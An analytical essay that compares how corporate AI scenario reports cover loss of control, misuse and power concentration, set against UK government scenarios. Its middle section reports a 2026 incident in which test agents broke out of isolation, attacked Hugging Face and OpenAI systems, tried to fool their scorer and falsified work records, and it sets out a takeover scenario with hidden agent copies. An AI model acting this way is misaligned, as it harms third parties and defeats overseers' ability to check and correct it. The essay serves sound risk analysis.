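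Whether a missing risk counts as an omission depends on what the publisher promises. EY makes a broad promise, presenting its four futures as a framework for strategic planning and risk assessment. Axios calls its four scenarios the most plausible ones emerging and tells chief executives to plan for "wild scenarios". *Beyond Tomorrow*, by Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy BCG, describes four worlds in 2050 and says they represent the likely range in which leaders will have to operate. The World Economic Forum promises less. Its subject is jobs, and it offers moves that prepare a business for "any scenario", by which it means faster or slower AI progress and workers who do or do not keep up.

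### A jobs report and an engineered virus

If a report on AI and jobs doesn't mention the danger that someone will use AI to engineer a virus, that doesn't count as an omission, even though such a virus could kill millions of people and close workplaces for months. The firms that read the report are deciding whom to hire, what to teach them and which tasks to automate. In a pandemic they would need sick pay, protective equipment and plans for remote work, whatever they had decided about training. Firms that had automated more would have some advantage, because software doesn't fall ill, but that is also true of natural pandemics, and a firm can deal with it in its ordinary emergency plan.

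A criminal who takes over a company's AI agent is also misusing AI, but a jobs report that recommends agents needs to cover this risk, even though it can leave out the virus. A firm that lets agents pay its invoices has to consider hijacking when it decides which tasks to automate and how many people to keep as checkers. It also has to consider that agents may act outside their instructions, so the report needs to cover that risk too.

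Some economic studies give no advice to test. Korinek and colleagues limit their three scenarios to AI's economic effects between 2026 and 2030 and don't tell companies what to do, so leaving out catastrophes is consistent with their purpose. A company that treated their extreme scenario as the worst AI could do would be misreading the study.

A scenario about the economy can still include other dangers, though. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran about severe economic disruption from AI. The players had to work out what a country would need if economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all collapse. Because the games are meant to help policymakers prepare, they would have been incomplete without the loss of control over AI.

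### Which risks to look for

The list of risks a publisher is checked against has to come from an outside source, because anyone could make a publisher look negligent by choosing an obscure enough risk. One official source is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry to help officials test policies. It concludes that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm if governments do not intervene. It names four sources of significant harm that do not depend on dramatic improvements in AI: cyberattacks, scientific abilities that can also be used for harm, AI systems operating outside human control, and human dependence on AI. It also projects that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI.

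Cyberattacks and harmful science are forms of misuse, and systems outside human control are a case of loss of control. Market concentration is the third risk to look for. Human dependence on AI is also on the official list, but the corporate sets cover it reasonably well. The Forum, for instance, puts it first among the risks of "Co-Pilot Economy".

Concentration of power has weaker official backing, because the office describes it in a scenario but does not present it as a general finding. The case for including it comes mainly from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers. It warns that AI may centralise power on an unprecedented scale in the hands of those who control models, chips and data centres.

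Managers can also find warnings like these in business publications. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports research on which risks could do the most harm within five years, and recommends that businesses watch for competitive pressure and dangerous AI capabilities. A publisher that offers executives a risk assessment can't easily claim that only governments need to consider such dangers.

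### How the UK government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science first developed its method in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they thought were most varied and informative.

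For the 2026 edition, the office largely kept the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, bringing the total to six. It rewrote every story and scored each one from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A low score for distribution means that a few companies and countries control the best AI. A high score for security means that AI stays under control and that malicious use is less frequent and less severe. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much stronger than that of 2026.

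| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029, after it begins to automate AI research. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with the government, which decides who may use the best systems. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, including a goal to resist human control. Some people raise concerns, but officials dismiss them because of the race with China and give the system control of critical infrastructure. Each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. People still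 sign off on decisions, but they barely understand the recommendations they approve.

"Open Frontier" is more useful for judging the corporate scenario sets, because in it AI progress slows after 2028 and things still go badly. Models that anyone can download become nearly as good as the best commercial ones. Criminals and states use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks, and defenders generally fall behind. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, some of which gather resources and evade shutdown. The office published this in June 2026, three months before OpenAI described how its own agents had broken into another company.

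A two-by-two matrix makes such futures easy to miss. Six uncertainties form 15 pairs, and security appears in only five. A team choosing two axes for a workshop on jobs will probably leave security out, as the Forum did.

The British scenarios also have limits. The office does not estimate how likely each one is, so including "Take-Off" shows only that the officials and experts involved found it plausible by 2030. The scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, which gives officials a neutral background for testing policies but makes the harms look worse than they might turn out to be. Most of them also assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption, although the office admits that it may not.

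### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary in whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress or a plateau, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

"Plateau" shows how much can depend on one training run. Developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investment dries up. In 2027 the leading company tries one last, enormous training run. If it disappoints, the result is "A bright winter", in which AI is cheap and useful and society has time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, with protections against abuse. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks those protections, and uncensored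 copies spread. Ransomware then cripples retailers, logistics networks and town governments, and small firms end up paying AI companies for protection against AI.

Corporate scenarios are meant for companies like those retailers and logistics firms, and the attacks on these firms don't require superintelligence. But in both of the Forum's slow-progress scenarios, the dangers for business are over-reliance, weak investment, skills shortages and rivalry between countries. A retailer that planned for slow progress using only the Forum's scenarios would have no reason to prepare for an attack.

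The centre's "Big AI" begins much like EY's "Collapse", with a few dominant firms. One of its endings covers the case where those firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. EY describes only the effect on other businesses.

### A scale with four steps

The following scale shows how far a publisher took a risk:

1. **Absent.** The risk does not appear.
2. **Mentioned.** The text names the risk, but no scenario depends on it.
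3. **Shapes a scenario.** The risk changes what happens in at least one future.
4. **Answered in the advice.** It shapes a scenario, and the publisher also recommends something that would make the harm less likely or less severe for the reader.

Each step requires the ones below it, so a general remark about good governance does not count as an answer to a danger that never appears in the stories. The table shows the highest step that each of four corporate sets reaches, with the British set for comparison.

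| Set | Loss of control | Misuse | Market concentration | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | **Answered**, for one future: keep human control of critical processes | **Mentioned**: disinformation is among the top risks | **Answered**, for one future: use more than one AI provider | **Shapes a scenario**: a few companies gain "unchecked influence" |
| EY | **Mentioned**: the introduction names "AI safety and control" | **Absent**: no future describes an attack | **Answered**: have several partners and own your data | **Mentioned**: "power shift" is a label for market dominance |
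| Lang and colleagues (BCG) | **Mentioned**: a shock that leaders need not plan for | **Answered**: invest in cyber resilience and watermarking | **Answered**: modular technology and shared computing capacity | **Shapes a scenario**: tech elites rule and democracy shrinks |
| Axios | **Mentioned**: the opening cites OpenAI's rogue agents | **Shapes a scenario**: a cyberattack or engineered virus | **Absent** | **Absent** |
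| Government Office for Science | **Shapes a scenario**: "Take-Off" | **Shapes a scenario**: "Open Frontier" | **Shapes a scenario**: two US firms lead in "Transformation Economy" | **Shapes a scenario**: one partnership controls access in "Take-Off" |

The British set does not include the fourth step because the office leaves the answers to individual departments and gives them methods for working them out. A department might choose a future it wants and work backwards to today, for example, or test a policy against all five scenarios. The office promises a tool for testing policies, so the set does not need to go beyond the third step.

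The scale favours longer documents, since BCG had a whole report in which to mention risks and Axios had a single page. Some scores also depend on judgement. In the Forum's "Age of Displacement", firms let agents make decisions with little or no oversight, so the agents are given control rather than taking it. A stricter reader could count that as only a mention of loss of control.

### What the table shows about each danger

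Three of the four corporate publishers recommend a response to market concentration, but none recommends one to concentration of power. Both risks can arise when a few companies own the best AI. Customers can protect themselves from a dominant supplier by finding a second one, as EY's *Four Futures of AI* recommends for its "Collapse" scenario. But a second supplier doesn't help voters or governments that can no longer hold the dominant one to account.

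BCG describes that loss of accountability in the most detail. In its scenario "Digital Darwinism", set in 2050, the richest 1 percent hold nearly half of the world's wealth and the share of countries that are democracies has fallen from 49 to 30 percent. Technology founders have funded experiments that replace town councils with algorithm-run platforms. Lang and colleagues advise companies to consider premium products for the elite and affordable ones for everyone else. They also recommend strong corporate governance that outsiders can audit. This would restrain the companies that adopt it, but not the people who hold power in the scenario.

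Misuse also features in BCG's most prosperous scenario, "AI Abundance". From 2032, attackers use AI to strike hospitals, power grids and transport in what the report calls the Compute Wars, affecting more than a billion people. In 2035 governments sign a treaty that requires disclosure and audits of very large AI models, and an economic boom follows. Because the scenario is set in 2050, after the attacks, its advice deals with new competitors and influencing regulators, although companies would have to survive the attacks to reach 2050. The report does discuss cyber resilience, but under "Digital Darwinism", as a way to win customers' trust.

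The Forum's advice on loss of control is also in the wrong place. The Forum lists "weakening control over AI agents" among the top risks of "Supercharged Progress", but advises firms in that future to redesign their business around "high-autonomy processes". Its closest advice on the problem there is to invest in leadership on AI governance. The clear instruction to keep oversight of critical processes appears under "The Age of Displacement". A firm that expected "Supercharged Progress" and followed only the advice for that future would give its agents more freedom as its control over them weakened.

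The nine no-regret moves do not fix this. Starting small limits the damage from early failures but does little once agents are running large parts of the business. The move on culture includes ethical guardrails, which the Forum presents as a way to address bias and build accountability and trust. Neither move tells a firm to limit what its agents can reach or to make sure it can switch them off. Another encourages firms to invest in workflows that use agents, so a firm that followed all nine could increase its exposure without increasing its control to match.

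None of the nine addresses concentrated power either. The closest is the advice to work with partners, which the Forum recommends as a way to gain expertise, information and new uses for AI. A firm could follow that advice by signing a deeper contract with the company that already dominates its market.

EY's *Four Futures of AI* warns in its introduction of considerable risks around AI safety and control, but none of its four futures is built around them. "Constraint" comes closest, but people there notice the malfunctions and slow down, so they can still correct the systems. EY says that "Transform", where AI makes decisions at scale, needs "stronger controls", but it describes no failure there that would show which controls a company needs.

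Two other corporate scenario sets do better on loss of control. Deloitte's reaches the fourth step, because its advice on checkpoints addresses the risk from unsupervised agents in "The hollowed middle". Nextcontinent's reaches the third step with its self-improving global AI, but its advice would not help bring that AI back under control.

### Which of the gaps are omissions

EY's failure to discuss misuse is the clearest omission. EY offers a risk assessment for companies that may soon run AI "at the core". The risk that an attacker could take over such a system would affect how much authority a sensible company gave it, but none of EY's four futures would lead a reader to consider that risk.

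The Forum can leave engineered viruses out of a paper about jobs. But the absence of hijacked agents counts as an omission, because they bear directly on the paper's advice to invest in agent workflows. So does the absence of control and concentrated power from the nine general moves, since the Forum ranks both among the top risks of its futures.

The Axios brief includes a catastrophe, as a brief on wild scenarios should, but it omits guidance on getting through an attack. Leaving out concentration is harder to justify by scope, although a one-page brief has to drop something.

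BCG is a special case because it excludes loss of control explicitly. Lang and colleagues list ten shocks, including an AI "Singularity" and a pathogen that infects 90 percent of humanity, and say they do not suggest that leaders plan for them. Lang (2026), in a newsletter also titled *Beyond Tomorrow*, defines the Singularity as AI "accelerating beyond human control". Excluding a risk openly is better than saying nothing about it, because readers know what is missing and can disagree.

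Whether the omission is justified depends partly on how likely the shocks are. Lang and colleagues describe them as improbable but give no figure. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implied a roughly 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2050, on a demanding definition. AGI is not the Singularity, and people might keep control of both. But if the AGI forecast is anywhere near right, a report on the world of 2050 needs to justify treating AI beyond human control as improbable. Lang and colleagues' other reason is that nobody can prepare adequately for every extreme shock. That may be true of all ten together, but a company could still be able to prepare for one of them.

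## Loss of control

BCG set aside AI "beyond human control" as too improbable to plan for. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on what the phrase means, and business writing tends to treat four different problems as one. An insurer that lets an AI agent settle claims could face all four.

| Problem | What happens at the insurer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An error | The agent reads a £1,200 repair bill as £12,000 and pays it | Test the agent and check large payments |
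| An unaccountable process | The agent refuses a valid claim, nobody can explain why, and each department says another one is responsible | Name a person who answers for refusals and can reverse them |
| An agent exceeding its permissions | The agent is barred from medical files, so it uses a doctor's login to read one | Limit what the agent can reach and watch what it does |
| A system that no one can correct | Staff try to shut the agent down, but copies keep running and alter the records that staff use to find them | Prevention only |

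Staff can recover the overpayment, reopen the refused claim and change the doctor's password, as long as someone can still correct the system. Loss of control in the full sense means that nobody can, and no company has reported a case of it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) published a scale that grades loss of control by its consequences. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than the threshold US agencies use for national emergencies. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

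All the insurer's problems would probably count as deviations, because one insurer's losses are small on a national scale. A weakness of grading by damage is that an agent nobody could have stopped gets the same grade as a misread bill if it happens to do little harm.

Official definitions also differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by two US senators whose definition includes any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended, which would cover the doctor's login. An international group of scientists that met in Singapore defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it. A company can therefore lose control of its agents many times under the bill's definition without ever meeting the scientists' definition.

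### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked in the required way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

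METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, describes what followed. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, left their isolation and began exchanging messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

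OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. No person had told them to do any of this. Some agents recognized the problem in their written reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because its goal was to find a solution, while another refused to take part.

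OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the security team opened an investigation into a related breach, repaired the affected system and let testing resume. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

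The two main accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that within hours the agents could already produce the flag for any task, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained the flag, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. OpenAI also describes agents worrying about the scorer, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis. The difference still matters because an agent that falsifies records undermines the evidence investigators rely on.

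How OpenAI learned of the attack is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that Hugging Face told OpenAI, whereas OpenAI says it was alerted by its own monitoring on 19 July. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

Others question how independent the investigation was. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on an online forum, wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American air-crash investigators have. METR took no payment, and says the report flags anything important that OpenAI removed. But the break-in at OpenAI was outside METR's remit, so outsiders must rely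 mostly on the company's account of it.

Courts may decide who is responsible. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported in September that a public interest group had sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. California also sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public about its testing. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has.

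### The argument for a permanent loss of control

The argument that people could lose control of AI for good is much older than this incident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous in 2014. In its usual form it has four premises:

1. Developers will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of those goals will differ from the ones the developers intended.
3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction.
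4. People will fail to notice or correct such a system in time.

The argument about loss of control does not require AI systems to have desires. It requires only that they keep pursuing an objective when blocked, as a chess program does when it finds a new line of attack after its opponent blocks the old one. Safety researchers can therefore accept much of what critics say when they deny that AI systems have goals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said on X that talk of "rogue" AI mistakes a faulty reward, on a task that people set and with tools that people supplied, for autonomy, Common Dreams reported. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems that persist in this way, because customers want agents that finish long tasks without help. The agents in July were less organised than "swarm" suggests, since they got in each other's way and ignored requests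 to pause. But hundreds of them kept working towards a shared aim for days.

The premise about unintended goals rests on how developers train these systems. They reward results they can measure, and the system learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what they wanted. OpenAI recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, which supports a sceptic's view that these are ordinary bugs, but it may not observe the most elaborate ones. It discovered only after the attack that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Hugging Face had to deal with a serious intrusion even though the agents were only trying to pass a test, a goal that a sceptic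 could call petty.

The premise that systems have an incentive to keep acting doesn't require a survival instinct. A robot sent to fetch a parcel can't fetch it if somebody switches it off, so staying on helps with almost any task. But a system may have this incentive and never act on it, especially if its tasks are short and its developers train it to stop when told. The evidence from July is mixed. Several agents volunteered for risky experiments that ended their own runs early, so they were not protecting themselves. Yet OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information because it might help the group. These findings support the claim that systems seek resources much better than the claim that they resist shutdown.

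Critics have the strongest case on the last premise, about oversight. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, set up its isolation badly and then described the result as a feat by a brilliant machine. The security expert Dan Guido called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. On this view, governments should impose the same requirements they impose on other careless firms, such as incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties.

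Klonick also thinks that such warnings serve as advertising, since a company that says it fears its own product implies that the product is powerful. That is a good reason to distrust the language a developer uses, but it casts only weak doubt on whether the attack happened. Klonick does not think OpenAI staged the attack, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls that theory ridiculous, because the company failed to notice the attack for days and law enforcement became involved.

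A more careful company could probably have prevented this attack. The safety researchers reply that being careful gets harder as agents become more capable and more numerous. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. If people need AI to check AI, even an honest and well-funded overseer can miss things. But OpenAI regained control within about two weeks of the test's start, so the July incident is evidence that oversight can fail temporarily, not that it will fail permanently.

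The chances of the four premises multiply, like those of the steps in a scenario. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 41 percent chance, and if each has a 50 percent chance, the conclusion has about a 6 percent chance. Nobody has the data to determine these numbers, and much of the disagreement between safety researchers and their critics is about the number for the oversight premise. Even 6 percent would be a very high chance of a permanent catastrophe by the standards of any other industry.

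Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the danger is closer than most do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judged that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them, and more capable models later join in. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control how it builds new models. Governments and armed forces that rely on those models would then be exposed too. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

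The percentage is a personal impression. It reflects how much agents' behaviour has changed in scale, cooperation and deception more than how much a takeover would require. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. This worries Cotra, because agents that did try to hide might give no such clear warning.

### Handing over one decision at a time

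People could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved steadily and every system did roughly what its owner asked.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because these institutions need people. Shops sell coffee at a price workers can afford because workers have wages, and workers have wages because employers need them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century. If AI did the work instead, the wages would stop, and so would much of the pressure on companies to make what people want. Deliberate control would weaken as well, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

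A supermarket chain could lose control of its ordering through steps that were each sensible at the time. It starts using AI to suggest orders, which its buyers approve. The suggestions are good, and a rival that skips the approval step restocks faster, so the chain skips it too. Next the AI chooses suppliers and negotiates prices, mostly with the suppliers' own AI. The chain stops training buyers because it expects not to need them. Ten years later, the directors dislike what the system stocks, but nobody in the company can do the job without it, and switching it off would empty the shelves.

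Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push most firms to reduce human oversight, because those that insist on close oversight could fall behind. Laws also haven't caught up with AI, so employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. The firms that gain would have money to influence politics and culture, which could weaken the institutions that might restrain them. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

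In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps on public payments, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can put these to more profitable use. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places most of the remedies in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs when work disappears.

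Stix and colleagues exclude this form of lost control, disempowerment, from their proposed scale because it is so uncertain. That is understandable, since they need scenarios they can grade, but a company using their scale would not look for it.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In practice, people form movements, change laws and reject products, often before a danger arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a backlash. One of the four futures in the Axios brief for chief executives is a backlash of this kind, in which politicians turn against AI.

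Jedlička is probably right that people would resist gradually losing power. But their resistance would include major social conflict, and it works best while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues' case is therefore strongest if the handover of power is too slow to alarm anyone and goes far before people object. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which labour's share of American income falls to 45 percent by 2030, would be fast, so it might provoke the resistance that Jedlička expects.

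### How close the World Economic Forum comes

"The Age of Displacement" includes most elements of gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, automation costs much less than retraining, so firms neglect their workers' skills. Technology does up to 90 percent of tasks in the most exposed industries. Some governments try to restrict AI, but competition makes the restrictions politically and economically untenable. Outages and restrictions on computing power destabilise whole economies, and governments wonder how democratic oversight can work when autonomous systems make key decisions. The World Economic Forum describes the dominant AI firms as "state-like".

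The two accounts differ on why firms hand decisions to AI agents. In the Forum's scenario, they do it because they can't find skilled workers, which implies that better training would solve much of the problem. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, they do it because AI decides faster and more cheaply, which would be true however well trained the workers were. Training might even speed up the handover by giving firms more people who can set agents up.

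The Forum's scenario also ends in 2030 and does not address whether anyone could reverse the change. The Forum advises firms in this scenario to keep people in control of critical processes, but by its own account of competition, a firm that does so alone may lose business to its rivals. A single company can't fix that, but it could ask regulators to require the same minimum of human control from its rivals. The Forum does tell firms to engage with regulators, though mainly about automation and the redesign of work.

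### Reliability, accountability and trust

Most corporate scenarios discuss control in the terms companies already use for quality and compliance. EY's "Constraint" is about unreliable AI, Deloitte's advice stresses accountability, and PwC builds its best future on trust. Business commentators read the July attack the same way. In Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs an AI governance network, blamed oversight that treats AI as a tool companies can control with documents and fixed settings.

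This vocabulary covers errors and unaccountable processes, which are probably the most common problems for a company that buys AI. It also fits much of what went wrong at OpenAI, where one team saw the agents' messages in May but the people who led the July response did not understand their importance. An ordinary rule about who must be told and who can stop a test might have ended the incident before Hugging Face was involved.

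Reliability, however, is usually measured by how often a system gets a task wrong, which assumes the errors are scattered. If the insurer's agents mishandle 1 percent of 10,000 claims, about 100 go wrong, and an auditor who checks 500 at random should find around five. That calculation fails if the agents have learned which records the auditor reads. The July agents were persistent and good at their work, so they were not unreliable in the usual sense, but they used their skill against the check itself. Their misconduct was also concentrated, since 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. A firm that tests agents on routine work could therefore see an excellent score and learn little about what they do when a task is impossible.

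Making someone accountable for a decision helps only if that person can still change it. The supermarket directors remain fully accountable for a purchasing system they can't do without. Trust is an even weaker safeguard, because it only describes what people believe about a system. In the UK government's "Take-Off" scenario, trusting officials give a system with hidden goals control of critical infrastructure. A company that treats its staff's distrust of agents as an obstacle to adoption could lose a useful warning.

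All three ideas also focus on a company's own AI. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it, so no rule about its own use of AI would have kept them out. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The first out-of-control agent that most companies encounter may belong to another organisation.

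## Misuse and concentration of power

Nobody had told the AI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to attack. The intrusion would have looked much the same to the victim if someone had, but it would then have been a case of misuse, in which the AI works as its user intends. Concentration of power is also deliberate, and happens when a few people use AI to gain control that courts, voters or rivals can no longer check. Training AI systems to follow instructions more reliably would help against loss of control, but it would do nothing to prevent misuse or concentration of power. It could make both worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a criminal or a dictator.

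### Why AI lets more people do serious harm

Few people have both the desire and the skill to cause mass harm. AI can give expert help to those who have the desire but not the skill. It can also let a competent criminal gang attack many more targets, because agents do the routine work.

An invented example shows why safety researchers worry so much about novices. Suppose ten experts are willing to build a certain weapon, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and 10,000 novices are willing to build it too, each with a one in 100,000 chance. The expected number of successes is 1 among the experts and 0.1 among the novices. If AI doubles the experts' chance, it adds one expected success. If it raises the novices' chance to just one in 1,000, it adds almost ten.

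The example assumes that everyone who is willing actually tries. Much dangerous information has been online for decades and very few people have used it, so a lack of motive or persistence may protect the public more than a lack of skill does. But a lack of skill has stopped some determined groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, and in 1995 it used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway instead. A group like that also needs many helpers, any of whom might go to the police, so AI that replaces some of them also removes potential informers.

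### What tests show about cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well frontier systems can attack software. Like METR, it estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. These rates mean nearly threefold and nearly sixfold growth per year.

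Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, it would take almost two years to reach eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

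These test networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access already gained. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human experts have timed themselves on them. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attack on a large bank with a security team watching. They are more relevant to an attack on a small supplier of that bank whose only IT employee is away. AISI also capped how much computing each model could use on the timed tasks so that it could compare models over time, which makes recent models look weaker than they are.

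According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that criminals and government-backed hackers now use general-purpose AI in their attacks. More than 30 countries back the report. Part of the evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses, which show misuse of their own services, but no company can see what people do with downloaded models. The analyses also do not establish how much extra damage AI caused, since some of the attackers would have managed without it.

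### What tests show about biological weapons

In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help. Kate Klonick's point that warnings can serve as advertising applies here too, but the companies did more than issue warnings, since safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers.

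AISI has more direct evidence. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports an experiment in which non-experts tried to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet. AISI tested the plans in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI published the results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which adds that models are quickly overtaking human experts on AISI's tests.

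What a fivefold increase means in practice depends on the starting rate. If one novice in 100 could write the plan without AI, about five can with it. If ten could, almost fifty can. Writing a plan is also only one of the steps. If AI didn't help with the others, the overall chance of success would still rise about fivefold, because the chances of the separate steps multiply, but it could still be tiny. The finding about laboratory tasks suggests that AI does help somewhat with the later steps.

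In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report, Fattahi (2026) notes that 23 percent of the best-performing AI tools made for biology could be misused. Most researchers use these tools for ordinary science, including medicine, so a ban would seriously hinder useful research.

Outsiders will probably never see the best evidence of how much AI can help with weapons. The international report warns that publishing studies on the subject could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, and that governments often classify the data. Planners therefore can't conclude that the danger is small because there is little public evidence of it.

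### When a firm's own product does the harm

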